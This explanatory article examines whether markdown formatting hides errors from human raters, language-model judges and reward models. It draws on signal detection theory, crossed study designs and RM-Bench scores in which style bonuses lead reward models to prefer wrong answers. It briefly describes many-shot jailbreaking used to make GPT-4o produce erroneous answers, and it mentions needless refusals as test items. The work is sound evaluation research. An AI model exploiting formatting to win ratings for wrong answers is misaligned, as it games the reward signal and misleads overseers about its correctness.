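# Whether heavily formatted language model answers hide errors from human and model raters

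## What does it mean for formatting to hide an error?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often answer with headings, bullet points, bold text and tables where a person would write ordinary paragraphs. The companies that build them collect ratings of these answers from people and from other models, and use the ratings in training. Formatting hides an error when a rater who would catch a false statement in a paragraph misses the same statement in, for example, a bulleted list. Whether this happens is a separate question from whether raters prefer answers with more formatting, which they often do. A rater could like bullet points and still catch every mistake in them, or miss mistakes because of bullet points without liking them.

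### Formatted answers and their raters

Markdown is a way of formatting text with ordinary keyboard characters. A hash sign at the start of a line makes it a heading, a hyphen makes it a bullet point, and a pair of asterisks on either side of a word makes it bold. Chatbots write these characters, and the screen shows them as formatting. A chatbot's use of markdown is often enough to identify it. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) replaced the words in chatbot answers with a filler and kept only the markdown. A classifier could still pick the right chatbot out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The same method did little better than chance on base models, which developers have trained only on large bodies of text and not yet on how to answer people, probably because base models mostly write plain text. Heavy formatting therefore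 seems to develop in the later stages of training.

Take the question of how many years passed between the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope and 2025. A wrong answer in plain prose might run:

> The Hubble Space Telescope went into orbit in 1992. Subtracting 1992 from 2025 gives 33. So 33 years passed between the launch and 2025.

With markdown formatting it becomes:

> - The Hubble Space Telescope went into orbit in **1992**.
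> - Subtracting 1992 from 2025 gives **33**.
> - So **33 years** passed between the launch and 2025.

The telescope launched in 1990, so the right answer is 35. Both versions contain the same words, including the mistake. If raters catch the mistake less often in the list, the layout caused the difference.

The rater may be a human annotator, often a crowdworker, or a language model judge, which is a general language model prompted to score an answer or choose between two. It may also be a reward model, a more specialised model that developers train to give an answer a single score. They then use that score as the target when they train a chatbot.

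Reward models are trained on preference pairs, which are two answers to the same prompt with a label marking the better one. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists human annotators, expert raters, AI feedback and automatic task checks as possible sources of labels. It warns that if the rejected answers are all obviously bad, a model may learn preferences about format but nothing about subtle truthfulness. People also judge answers under time pressure and with unclear instructions, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes the case of a labeller who rewards a wrong answer for its confidence.

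Developers usually fit the reward model with a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model, which the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out. If two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that a rater prefers the first is

1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

Two answers with equal scores each have a predicted 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%. Training adjusts the scores to fit the recorded labels as closely as possible. In preference training, developers then change the chatbot so that it produces preferred answers more often and rejected ones less often. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this sequence as reward modelling followed by fine-tuning. The labels used throughout record which answer was preferred, but not why.

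### Three effects under one name

Suppose raters score wrong answers higher when they are formatted as lists. People who say the formatting "hides" the errors could mean any of three things.

One way formatting can hide an error is by reducing the rater's sensitivity, which is their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. A rater who would have paused at the incorrect "1992" in the paragraph reads past it in the list, but is no less suspicious of correct lists than of correct paragraphs.

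Another possible effect is a leniency shift, in which the rater flags fewer formatted answers, whether right or wrong. The rater then misses more wrong answers but also raises fewer false alarms about right ones. The rater can still tell the two apart as well as before, but needs stronger evidence of an error before flagging an answer.

A rater who notices the wrong year, and would report it if asked, may still give the list the higher mark because it is easier to use. In that case, the layout outweighs the error but doesn't hide it.

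Research on features other than formatting shows that it can be hard to tell whether raters missed an error or noticed it but gave more weight to other qualities of the answer. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), one group of crowdworkers marked specific errors in 900 model outputs, and a different group rated the overall quality of the same outputs from 1 to 5. Factual errors lowered the quality scores much less than refusals to answer did. The quality raters may have noticed the factual errors and given them less weight, but since a different group marked the errors, the raters may equally have missed many of them.

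In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues varied how assertive the answers sounded and compared the crowdworkers' error marks with their own careful annotation of a subset. This time the crowdworkers had looked for factual errors but reported too few, and the shortfall was larger for assertive answers. Because the experiment compared overall error rates, it does not show whether an assertive tone made errors harder to see or made the crowdworkers more willing to trust everything.

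A vote on which answer is better is even less informative. Imagine 100 raters who compare a correct answer in plain text with a wrong one in bullet points. Forty vote for the wrong one, but only 17 would have if both had been in plain text. The other 23 may have missed the error, the tidy list may have made them more willing to give the answer the benefit of the doubt, or they may have seen the error and still found the list more useful. The vote count and the preference pairs that a developer takes from it are the same in every case.

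A more lopsided vote would narrow the possibilities a little. Raters who miss the error and do not care about layout have no reason to prefer either answer, so they should split about evenly. If 60 out of 100 chose the wrong answer, lost sensitivity alone could not explain the result. We still could not tell from the vote whether the other cause was leniency or a liking for lists, or whether some of the 60 had also missed the error.

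### Measuring sensitivity

To separate lost sensitivity from leniency, a researcher needs to know both the share of wrong answers that a rater flags (the detection rate, or hit rate) and the share of right answers that the same rater flags (the false-alarm rate). Psychologists have a standard method for combining the two rates, signal detection theory, which they first used to study perception.

Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, stress that the hit rate alone reflects both the ability to discriminate and the general tendency to say yes. In one of their examples, factory quality inspectors find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because they become less inclined to reject items rather than because they see less well. This diagnosis has led to remedies that would fail if the inspectors were seeing less well.

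The theory assumes that each answer leaves the rater with some degree of suspicion. Wrong answers arouse more of it on average, though the two groups overlap, and the rater flags whatever exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in units of their standard deviation:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

The function z takes a proportion and gives the point on the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, that has that proportion of the area under the curve to its left. So z(50%) is 0, z(5%) is −1.64 and z(70%) is 0.52. A d' of 0 means that the rater cannot tell wrong from right, and higher values mean better discrimination.

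The criterion c measures the position of the threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models, defines it as c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]. A rater with a positive c is reluctant to flag errors.

An invented example shows the two at work. With plain text, a rater flags 70% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. With markdown, the rater flags only 55% of the wrong answers. What this means depends on the right answers:

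| Condition | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 70% | 20% | 1.37 | 0.16 |
| Markdown, sensitivity lost | 55% | 20% | 0.97 | 0.36 |
| Markdown, rater more lenient | 55% | 11% | 1.35 | 0.55 |

Suppose formatting lowers the share of wrong answers a rater flags from 70% to 55%. If the rater still flags 20% of right answers, d' falls from 1.37 to 0.97, and the formatting has made errors harder to pick out. If the rater now flags only 11% of right answers, d' is 1.35, almost unchanged, and the rater has only become more lenient. A study that reported only the drop from 70% to 55% could not distinguish the two cases. Overall accuracy would not distinguish them either, because it falls in both. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, it falls from 75% to 67.5% in the first case and to 72% in the second. The criterion, c, also needs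 careful interpretation, because it rises even when the rater treats right answers exactly as before. It measures the threshold from the midpoint between the right and wrong answers, and that midpoint moves when the two groups draw closer together.

The table would not identify a rater who gives layout more weight than errors. That rater still flags 70% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, keeps a d' of 1.37, and then votes for the wrong list anyway. In practice, flags and votes may not be so separate. Hosking and colleagues also showed their crowdworkers some responses that belonged to a different prompt, and the crowdworkers marked these as less factual, although being off topic does not make a statement false. They seem to have formed an overall impression first and let it affect their judgment of factuality. Similarly, raters who like a list's layout might be less likely to flag it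 as wrong.

Language model judges can change their threshold without losing sensitivity. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked five models to accept or reject restaurant recommendations, half of which contained a planted error. They kept each recommendation and its evidence fixed and varied how elaborately the accompanying text described how the recommendation had been checked. When the evidence did not identify which restaurant each review described, the most elaborate accounts raised the rejection rate for correct recommendations from 39% to 60% and lowered accuracy from 0.80 to 0.70. The judges rejected at least 99% of the wrong recommendations throughout, and sensitivity (d') stayed between 2.25 and 2.68, so the fall in accuracy reflected a stricter threshold.

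That shift was towards suspicion rather than leniency, and extra text caused it, not markdown. The errors were also easy to catch because a review exposing each one was always visible. Raters missed almost none, so an estimate of d' depends on a handful of judgments, and a modest loss of sensitivity could have gone unnoticed.

Research on misinformation ran into the same problem with people. In the online game *Bad News*, players spread fake news to learn its tricks, and early evaluations found that they trusted false headlines less afterwards. In *Re-examining the bad news game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025) argue that average trust ratings don't separate discernment from general scepticism. A reanalysis of the earlier data had found that, in all but two cases, players became more sceptical of both true and false news without getting better at telling them apart. Seabrooke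 and colleagues' own experiment, with 150 Indian participants, found no significant change in scepticism or discernment.

d' is independent of the threshold only if suspicion follows a bell curve for both right and wrong answers and the two curves are equally wide. Stanislaw and Todorov call the assumption of equal width particularly doubtful. Researchers can't test it with yes-or-no flags and need graded ratings, such as a scale from "certainly wrong" to "certainly right". If some errors in formatted answers stand out sharply while others go unnoticed, the curve for wrong answers gets wider, and d' can change when only the threshold has moved. Small differences in d' therefore deserve caution.

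Votes measure sensitivity if the rater must pick the right answer out of two and favours neither in advance. There is then no threshold to shift, and the theory predicts how often the rater succeeds from d' alone. A d' of 1.37 gives 83% correct choices, hence the 17 mistaken votes among plain answers, and a d' of 0.97 gives 75%. A rater with a formatting preference fails this condition whenever only one of the two answers has markdown.

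Two raters with equal discrimination can have very different thresholds, and *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) concludes that they need different remedies. This matters for training because developers can correct leniency by moving the threshold, and can ask about correctness separately if formatting outweighs it in the ratings. But when raters lose sensitivity, the ratings themselves lose information about errors.

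### Factual errors and reasoning errors

An error can be one of fact or of reasoning, and raters have to check for the two differently. A factual error is a false statement about the world, which a rater can look up. A reasoning error is a step that does not follow from what came before, and a rater has to follow the argument to find it.

The Hubble answer above contains a factual error, the claim that the telescope was launched in 1992. The example comes from *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool for finding mistakes in the reasoning that language models write out. The tool searches the web for evidence on factual claims. To check the reasoning, it translates each step and its premises into formal logic and tests whether the conclusion follows. The 1992 date fails the search. Subtracting 1992 from 2025 is a valid step, but the resulting answer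 is wrong because the date is wrong.

Suppose the answer gave the correct year, 1990, and then stated that 2025 minus 1990 is 25. A search would confirm the year, but only a rater who did the subtraction would find the mistake. In longer answers, the relevant premise may be several paragraphs earlier. Before designing their tool, the same researchers surveyed nine experienced users about an example of model reasoning that contained errors. Some said they verified statements by searching online or comparing them with what they already knew. Four had trouble tracing conclusions back to their premises. Nine people are too few to measure how much harder that is, and the texts were far longer than a typical chatbot answer. Still, checking an inference is plainly a different task from checking a date, because the rater has to read at least two lines together instead of one. A layout that doesn't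 affect lookups might therefore still make faulty steps easier or harder to find.

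## How can a study change the layout and keep the errors fixed?

Formatting could make raters worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, make them more lenient, or appeal to them because they like lists. To separate these effects, researchers need four versions of every answer: a right one and a wrong one, each in plain text and in markdown. Statisticians call this a crossed design because each kind of content appears in each layout.

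### The crossed design

For the Hubble question, the four versions would be:

| | Plain text | Markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1990 and 35 years, in a paragraph | The same words in a bulleted list |
| Wrong answer | 1992 and 33 years, in a paragraph | The same words in a bulleted list |

Each rater sees one version of an answer and says whether it contains an error. Raters who say yes also mark what they think is wrong, so the researchers can tell whether a rater found the known error, such as a wrong year, or objected to something else. The researchers then calculate each layout's detection rate from the answers with errors and its false-alarm rate from the correct answers.

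Lost sensitivity would appear as an interaction between layout and correctness, where the layout changes how raters treat wrong answers relative to right ones. In signal detection theory, this interaction is d' for plain text minus d' for markdown. In the invented example above, the difference is 0.40 for the rater who lost sensitivity and 0.02 for the one who only became more lenient. Subtracting raw percentages would mislead, as overall accuracy does, because the lenient rater's gap between wrong and right answers also narrows, from 50 points to 44.

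Raters can also vote between pairs of the same four versions. When a right and a wrong answer are both in markdown, or both in plain text, a preference for markdown favours neither. If raters pick the right answer less often in the markdown pairs than in the plain text pairs, they are worse at telling the two answers apart in markdown. Pairs with the same content in different layouts measure the formatting preference alone. If layout outweighs errors without hiding them, raters will flag errors and pick the right answer in same-format pairs equally often in both formats, and only the votes between formats will shift towards markdown.

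Flags and votes should come from separate groups of raters, or at least the flags should come first, because a rater's overall impression can affect their judgment of factuality, as seems to have happened with Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers. The study also has to keep the wording of the question fixed. In *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (2024), language models asked to "detect errors" found about 17 percentage points more of them, on average, than models asked whether the response was valid, even though both requests used the same definition of an error. Those models are old now, but instructions still affect newer ones. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), a longer prompt with more context lowered the study's measure of leniency from 81.3% to 52.4%, while accuracy stayed near 96%.

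*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) used a crossed design to separate finding errors from reporting them, though it did not study layout. It varied four features of a judging task, ran every combination on the same 166 answers, and recorded both the share of errors found and the number of false alarms per error-free answer. Whether the judge saw the source text determined what it detected, and the instructions determined what it reported. The paper drew this distinction after the fact, so it needs testing again, but the paper could not have drawn it without counting false alarms as well as errors found.

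### Two simpler designs

Most experiments on layout use fewer than four versions. The simplest shows raters the same content in two layouts. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) formally defines a judge as biased if its average score changes when an edit alters the surface of an answer but preserves its facts and logic. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) built 50 such pairs, each with one answer in markdown and one in plain prose. An unbiased judge should call each pair a tie. He showed each pair in both orders and subtracted the share of votes for prose from the share for markdown. The difference ranged from 0.10 to 0.76 across the five judges, so all of them favoured markdown to some degree.

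This design isolates a formatting preference well, but it cannot show whether formatting hides errors. The two answers contain the same mistakes, if any, so a judge that prefers markdown gets the same score whether it catches every error or none.

A second design pairs a formatted wrong answer with a plain right one, as Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) did with maths solutions in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*. If raters almost always choose the right answer, formatting cannot be hiding or outweighing many errors of that kind, unless the raters dislike markdown enough to cancel the harm. If they often choose the wrong answer, their votes don't show whether formatting hid the error, formatting outweighed it, or the raters could not have solved the problem in any layout.

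Adding pairs in which both answers are plain would rule out that possibility by showing how often raters fail without any formatting. Adding pairs in which both are in markdown would then distinguish a loss of sensitivity to errors from a preference for markdown. The researchers will have made all four versions by then, so they might as well collect flags too.

### Making the versions

The design assumes that the two versions of an answer differ only in layout. To make the second version, researchers can use fixed rules to remove formatting marks from a formatted answer or add them to a plain one, or they can have a language model rewrite the answer.

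Removing formatting marks by rule keeps the words but can leave poor prose. Writers of lists tend to omit connectives such as "because" and "so", since the layout suggests how the items relate, and removing the bullets leaves the plain version with neither. Headings turn into stray phrases and a table becomes a string of cells. Raters may then miss errors in the plain version because it is hard to follow, which would make markdown look better than it is. The loss matters most for reasoning errors, where raters can use a word like "so" to find the step to check. A crude rule can even create errors. For example, deleting every asterisk turns `2*3*4` into `234`, and deleting every hyphen at the start of a line turns −5 into 5.

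Adding formatting marks to plain prose, as in the Hubble example, also keeps the words the same. The paragraph reads naturally because it was written as one, but the list may not, since few writers would bullet every sentence. A rule also can't easily produce headings or tables without adding or moving words. The researchers also have to decide what to bold, since bolding the incorrect year might draw attention to it and bolding everything else might draw attention away. Applying the same rule to the correct and incorrect versions at least puts the emphasis in the same place in both.

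A language model can rewrite an answer as a natural paragraph or list, but most unintended changes occur at this step. The rewrite may change the length, for example. In *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4o removed markdown from the correct maths answers, and their average length fell from 720 tokens (words or parts of words) to 500. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes a perfect rewrite, which changes one attribute and nothing else, as intractable to generate, and uses approximations instead.

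Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) showed in *RATE* that an imperfect rewrite can mislead. They added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite reviews to change whether they began with one. The first letter should not affect a reward model's score. But GPT-4o also corrected the typos without being asked, and one review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. Comparing originals with rewrites therefore made it look as if the reward model penalized opening vowels.

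Their remedy is to rewrite each answer twice. For layout, a model would turn a list into a paragraph and then back into a list, and the researchers would compare the paragraph with the second list. A typo corrected in the first step is missing from both, so it no longer affects the comparison. In the vowel experiment, this brought the estimated effect close to zero, as it should. The proof assumes that the side effects of rewriting are the same in both directions and add to the score independently of the attribute under study.

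Rewriting can change more than the layout in both conditions. A model that shortens an answer when it removes markdown may well lengthen it when it puts markdown back. If the first rewrite also corrects a seeded error, the error is missing from both texts, and the study can no longer use that answer to test error detection.

Suppose that layout has no effect on raters, who flag 70% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. A language model writes the markdown versions and corrects one wrong answer in five. Raters will then flag 70% of the answers that are still wrong and 20% of those that are now right, or 60% of the originally wrong answers overall. The detection rate will seem to have fallen by ten points with no change in false alarms, as it would if formatting had made raters less sensitive to errors.

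Reformatting an answer, converting it back and comparing the result with the original does not reliably show whether the reformatting changed the content. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026), language models edited a document and then reversed the edit, and the result was scored against the original. A poor first edit could still get a high score if it was easy to undo, and a low score could come from errors in either step.

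It is safer to write the correct answer in both layouts first, then introduce the error by making the same small substitution in each. The annotators in *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (2025) made false image descriptions by changing a single Chinese character. For the Hubble answer, a program can replace 1990 with 1992 and 35 with 33 in both layouts, then confirm that nothing else has changed.

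A study of human raters has to display the finished layout, because people who see raw hashes and asterisks see clutter instead of headings and bold text. Soumik did this for his two human annotators and describes it as exactly what the model judges saw. That isn't strictly true, because a language model reads the marks themselves as characters. Human and model raters therefore never see quite the same thing, even when they rate the same answer.

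### A false effect from faulty answers

*The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) describes in detail a study that went wrong at this stage. The study was meant to measure how well language model judges tell faithful answers from false ones in Turkish and English. For each Turkish pair, a language model read the opening of an encyclopedia article and wrote one answer faithful to it and one that contradicted it. The English pairs came from HaluEval, an established public collection. The judges were models from the DeepSeek, Gemini and GLM families.

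GLM scored about 64% on 500 Turkish pairs written by DeepSeek, compared with 96% in English. The 32-point gap seemed reliable, since it had first appeared in a sample of 50 and the 95% confidence interval for the Turkish score with 500 pairs was 60% to 68%. Ballı first explained the gap by GLM's training data and weaker Turkish. He then ran a controlled experiment in which Gemini wrote the Turkish pairs instead. GLM scored 100% on those and 61% on DeepSeek's, which seemed to show that GLM had trouble judging DeepSeek's pairs in particular.

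The effect was false because Ballı's program applied the same five-token limit to the judges' verdicts and to DeepSeek's writing. Five tokens are enough for "A" or "B" but not for a sentence. When Ballı read DeepSeek's "wrong" answers, he found that 81.0% were the clipped beginnings of polite openers such as "Of course", 12.2% repeated the right answer word for word, and 6.8% were other fragments. Gemini's answers had gone through a separate part of the program without that limit.

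Ballı raised the writing limit to 300 tokens and told the model to leave out the openers. The share of wrong answers that were usable rose from 0% to 98.8%, their average length rose from 2.1 words to 20, and GLM's score rose from 61% to 100%. The score's meaning is not entirely clear, because Ballı defines it in the method section as agreement between two calls that label the options differently, but treats it as accuracy in the results. The rate at which GLM chose the right answer, measured separately, rose less, from 84.5% to 99%.

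The fault also distorted Ballı's measure of markdown preference. Here the judges saw the same right answer twice, once plain and once with a bullet in front, and said which was more faithful. The shares choosing the bullet were:

| Judge | Answers of 1–2 words, English | Answers of 1–2 words, Turkish | Answers of 16 words or more, Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 24% | 43% | 81% |
| Gemini | 0% | 2% | 0% |
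| GLM | 90% | 89% | 65% |

DeepSeek preferred plain text for very short answers and markdown for longer ones, so the faulty data reversed its preference for longer answers. GLM did prefer markdown, but the data overstated how strongly it did so for longer text. Ballı had also taken the similar results in Turkish and English as a sign that language made no difference, but both sets happened to contain answers about two words long.

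He attributes the changes to length, which is plausible but not established. DeepSeek wrote the short Turkish answers and Gemini the long ones, so the writer changed along with the length. The two versions also always appeared in the same order. A judge that favoured one position would score near 0% or 100% whether or not bullets affected its choice, so Gemini's zeros may be unrelated to markdown. Putting one bullet in front of one answer is also a much smaller change than adding a page of headings and tables.

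Ballı explains the failure with a term from software engineering. A test oracle is a mechanism that decides whether a program's output is correct. Comparing the two texts is an easy oracle when a program makes a wrong answer by changing a number in a right one, but somebody has to read a wrong answer that a language model writes from scratch. As a demonstration, he had a program process 50 Turkish sentences, changing the first number in 30 and deliberately skipping 20. A text comparison identified all 20 skipped sentences and passed the other 30. That result is nearly true by definition, since the comparison looked for unchanged sentences, but it does show how little work such a check takes.

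For answers written by a language model, he proposes three checks before any statistics. The researcher reads 15 to 20 raw items in full from each combination of writer, language and prompt, and reports their average length, how many wrong answers merely copy the right one, and how many are openers or fragments. If the faulty share is 10% or more, the researcher fixes the problem or drops the condition.

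To have probability C of seeing at least one faulty item when a share p of the items is faulty, a reader must check at least ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p) items. For 99% confidence, that is 13 items if 30% are faulty, 21 if 20% are, and 44 if 10% are. Twenty items would very probably have exposed a model that corrected one error in five, provided the reader checked each seeded error. If the model corrects only one error in twenty, a sample of 20 has only a 64% chance of including a corrected one, and 99% confidence takes 90 items.

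### How many judgements?

Suppose that markdown really does lower the detection rate from 70% to 60%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of finding an effect that exists (80% power) and accept a 5% risk of announcing one that doesn't. The usual formula for comparing two proportions then gives the number of wrong answers that raters have to judge in each layout:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 353.

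The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and the 0.84 to the 80% power. A modest study can collect about 350 judgements per layout, but the number needed grows quickly as the effect shrinks. Detecting a fall of five points, from 70% to 65%, takes nearly 1,400 per layout.

Those figures cover only the fall in detection, which could still result from leniency. To show lost sensitivity, researchers have to test the interaction between layout and correctness, and the false-alarm rates add uncertainty to that test. If raters flag 20% of right answers in both layouts, the same calculation on the z scale gives about 790 judgements for each of the four versions, or about 3,200 in all.

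The formula also assumes that every judgement is independent, but ten verdicts on one answer tend to resemble each other because some errors are easier to spot than others. If they correlate at 0.1, and each answer appears in only one layout, the standard correction multiplies the required sample size by 1 + 9 × 0.1, raising it from 353 to about 670. Repeated verdicts from one rater cause the same problem. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), 180 usable responses formed only 13 independent clusters because responses to the same question shared marking points, so the confidence intervals were wide.

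When the same rater judges the same answers in both layouts, differences between answers largely cancel. Soumik compared prompts on the same 400 items and estimated that he could detect a change of 4 to 5 points. A language model can judge the two layouts in separate sessions, with no memory of the first. Human raters would remember the first version, so half of them would see a given answer in plain text and the other half in markdown, with the layouts swapped for the next answer. The analysis then has to account for differences in answer difficulty and rater strictness, which a mixed-effects regression does by estimating a separate baseline for each answer and each rater.

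## Do reward models choose wrong answers because they are better formatted?

Reward models often score a wrong answer above a right one when the wrong one is longer and more heavily formatted. The main evidence comes from RM-Bench, a test that Liu and colleagues published in October 2024. Later researchers have used it to measure the problem and to check attempts to fix it. Its scores clearly show that most reward models give points for style, but it is much harder to tell from them whether style also makes the models worse at noticing errors.

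### Right and wrong answers from one model

Earlier tests of reward models usually paired an answer from a strong language model with one from a weaker model, so a reward model could score well just by recognising the stronger model's style. Liu and colleagues had a single model, GPT-4o, write nearly all the answers in their test, both right and wrong.

Liu and colleagues took their chat questions from AlpacaEval, a public collection of prompts, and kept the 519 that involve factual knowledge. GPT-4o wrote a correct answer to each. They then got wrong answers from it by many-shot jailbreaking, in which a long run of examples leads a model to do something it would normally avoid. Their prompt showed GPT-4o 23 examples of how to corrupt a sentence with an error, then gave it the correct answer to corrupt in the same way. Human annotators checked that the correct answer was accurate and that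 the wrong one contained an error, and dropped the question if either check failed. In one pair that passed, the correct answer says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong one says quantum entanglement.

For mathematics and code, Liu and colleagues used errors that GPT-4o made on its own. They had it attempt each problem several times and kept one correct attempt and one incorrect one. They checked the maths against known answers and the code with unit tests, which compare a program's output with the expected output. This gave 529 maths pairs and 228 code pairs. Two attempts at the same problem can differ throughout, so these pairs are not minimal edits of each other.

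The safety scores have little bearing on whether formatting hides errors, because the reward model does not have to find a factual or reasoning error in the safety questions. In 157 of them, the prompt sounds dangerous but is harmless (for example, a question about killing an enemy in a video game), and the wrong answer is a needless refusal. In the other 284, the prompt is harmful, and the wrong answer, from an uncensored Llama model, complies with it.

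GPT-4o's ordinary answers were detailed and full of markdown. Liu and colleagues had it rewrite each one without the markdown, then summarise the plain version to get a concise one. Every question therefore has three right answers and three wrong ones, which makes nine pairings:

| | Wrong answer concise | Wrong answer detailed, plain | Wrong answer detailed, markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right answer concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
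| **Right answer detailed, plain** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Right answer detailed, markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

A reward model is correct on a pairing if it scores the right answer higher. The Easy, Normal and Hard scores are each the average accuracy over the three cells with that label. Guessing would score 50% on all of them. A reward model that always chose the answer with the richer style would score 100% on Easy and 0% on Hard.

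### Which reward models fall for style?

Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a small open reward model from the developer Skywork, had the highest average of the nearly 40 that Liu and colleagues tested. Its accuracy, in percent, was:

| Domain | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 94.7 | 80.0 | 33.9 |
| Mathematics | 87.6 | 65.9 | 28.4 |
| Code | 75.9 | 56.9 | 30.7 |
| Safety | 97.7 | 96.1 | 93.4 |
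| All four | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |

The overall Hard score of 46.6% is close to chance because it averages two very different results. In safety, the model almost always chose correctly, whatever the style. In the other three domains, it averaged 31%, choosing the wrong answer more than two times in three.

Not all reward models show this bias. Of the 36 with chat scores in Liu and colleagues' paper, 32 scored higher on Easy than on Hard, but four scored higher on Hard. One of the four, SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, scored 72.9% on Easy and 80.3% on Hard, so it seems to have favoured the plainer or shorter answer.

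Many newer reward models still have the problem. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2, a 2025 model from the Allen Institute for AI, scored only 43.8% on Hard (Sun, Yu and colleagues, *SteerRM*, 2026). Miao, Liang and Du (*AdaJudge*, 2026) trained reward models on about 40,500 human-labelled preference pairs and tried a new way of condensing a whole answer into one score. Their best model, built on Qwen3-8B, scored 43.0%.

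Skywork has made much more progress by selecting its training data carefully. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, describe how the company chose 26 million preference pairs from a pool of 40 million, and they reproduce the scores that Skywork reported for the resulting V2 series:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 90.7 | 75.8 | 43.8 |
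| AdaJudge on Qwen3-8B | 93.5 | 76.8 | 43.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 |

Markdown could not have hidden many errors from the last model. Its Normal score averages three cells, so even if it made no mistakes with concise and plain answers, it chose correctly in at least 90.7% of the comparisons between two markdown answers. These scores may overstate its ability, though, because RM-Bench takes its questions from public collections, and a pool of 40 million preference pairs could easily contain some of them.

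### Points for style, or errors overlooked?

The simplest explanation of the Hard scores is a style bonus. Suppose a reward model adds a fixed number of points for length and markdown, and subtracts a fixed number for an error, regardless of style. The bonus then helps the right answer on Easy, cancels out on Normal and helps the wrong answer on Hard.

If so, the bonus should raise Easy above Normal by as much as it pulls Hard below it. Percentages are a poor scale for checking this, because an advantage that lifts accuracy from 50% to 73% would lift it from 90% to only 96%. Log-odds correct for that. They are the natural logarithm of the number of right choices divided by the number of wrong ones, so 50% becomes 0 and 73% becomes about 1. On this scale, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scores:

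- Easy: ln(89.0 / 11.0) = 2.09
- Normal: ln(74.7 / 25.3) = 1.08
- Hard: ln(46.6 / 53.4) = −0.14

The midpoint of Easy and Hard is 0.98, or 73% accuracy, which is close to Normal's 74.7%. Half the distance between Easy and Hard, about 1.1, is a rough measure of the bonus. The arithmetic is crude because it pools four domains of very different difficulty. Within single domains the fit is a little worse but still fair. The midpoints predict Normal scores of 75% in chat, 63% in mathematics and 54% in code, and the actual scores are 80%, 66% and 57%.

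Normal would fall near the midpoint of Easy and Hard even if the reward model detected errors better in some styles than in others, so this result isn't good evidence that it detects them equally well in every style. A reward model gives each answer a single score, whatever answer it is paired with. The Normal pairings use each of the six answers once, and the Easy and Hard pairings together use each of them twice. The right answers' average lead over the wrong ones must therefore be the same in the Normal pairings as in the Easy and Hard pairings combined.

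Two invented reward models show the difficulty, with only two layouts to keep things simple:

| | Right, plain | Wrong, plain | Right, markdown | Wrong, markdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style bonus only | 5.0 | 3.5 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| Bonus and hidden errors | 5.0 | 3.0 | 6.5 | 5.5 |

For the model in the upper row, an error lowers the score by 1.5 points in either layout. For the model in the lower row, the drop is 2 points in plain text but only 1 in markdown, so markdown halves the penalty. Yet for both models, the right answer's average lead is 3.5 points on Easy, 1.5 on Normal and −0.5 on Hard. No calculation from those three averages alone can distinguish the models.

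Hidden errors alone cannot explain the scores. A reward model that missed every error and favored no style would choose at random and score about 50%. Skywork's model scored 28.4% on Hard in mathematics, so style must have raised its ratings of the wrong answers.

The size of the bonus also varies greatly between models that are about equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones. In mathematics, InternLM2-20B-Reward scored only slightly higher than Skywork's model on Normal (68.2% against 65.9%) but far higher on Hard (67.4% against 28.4%). When Miao and colleagues applied their new scoring method to Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, Normal accuracy rose from 60.2% to 66.0% while Hard accuracy fell from 34.7% to 21.1%. The reward model had become better at identifying the right answer when the styles matched, but much easier to mislead when they differed.

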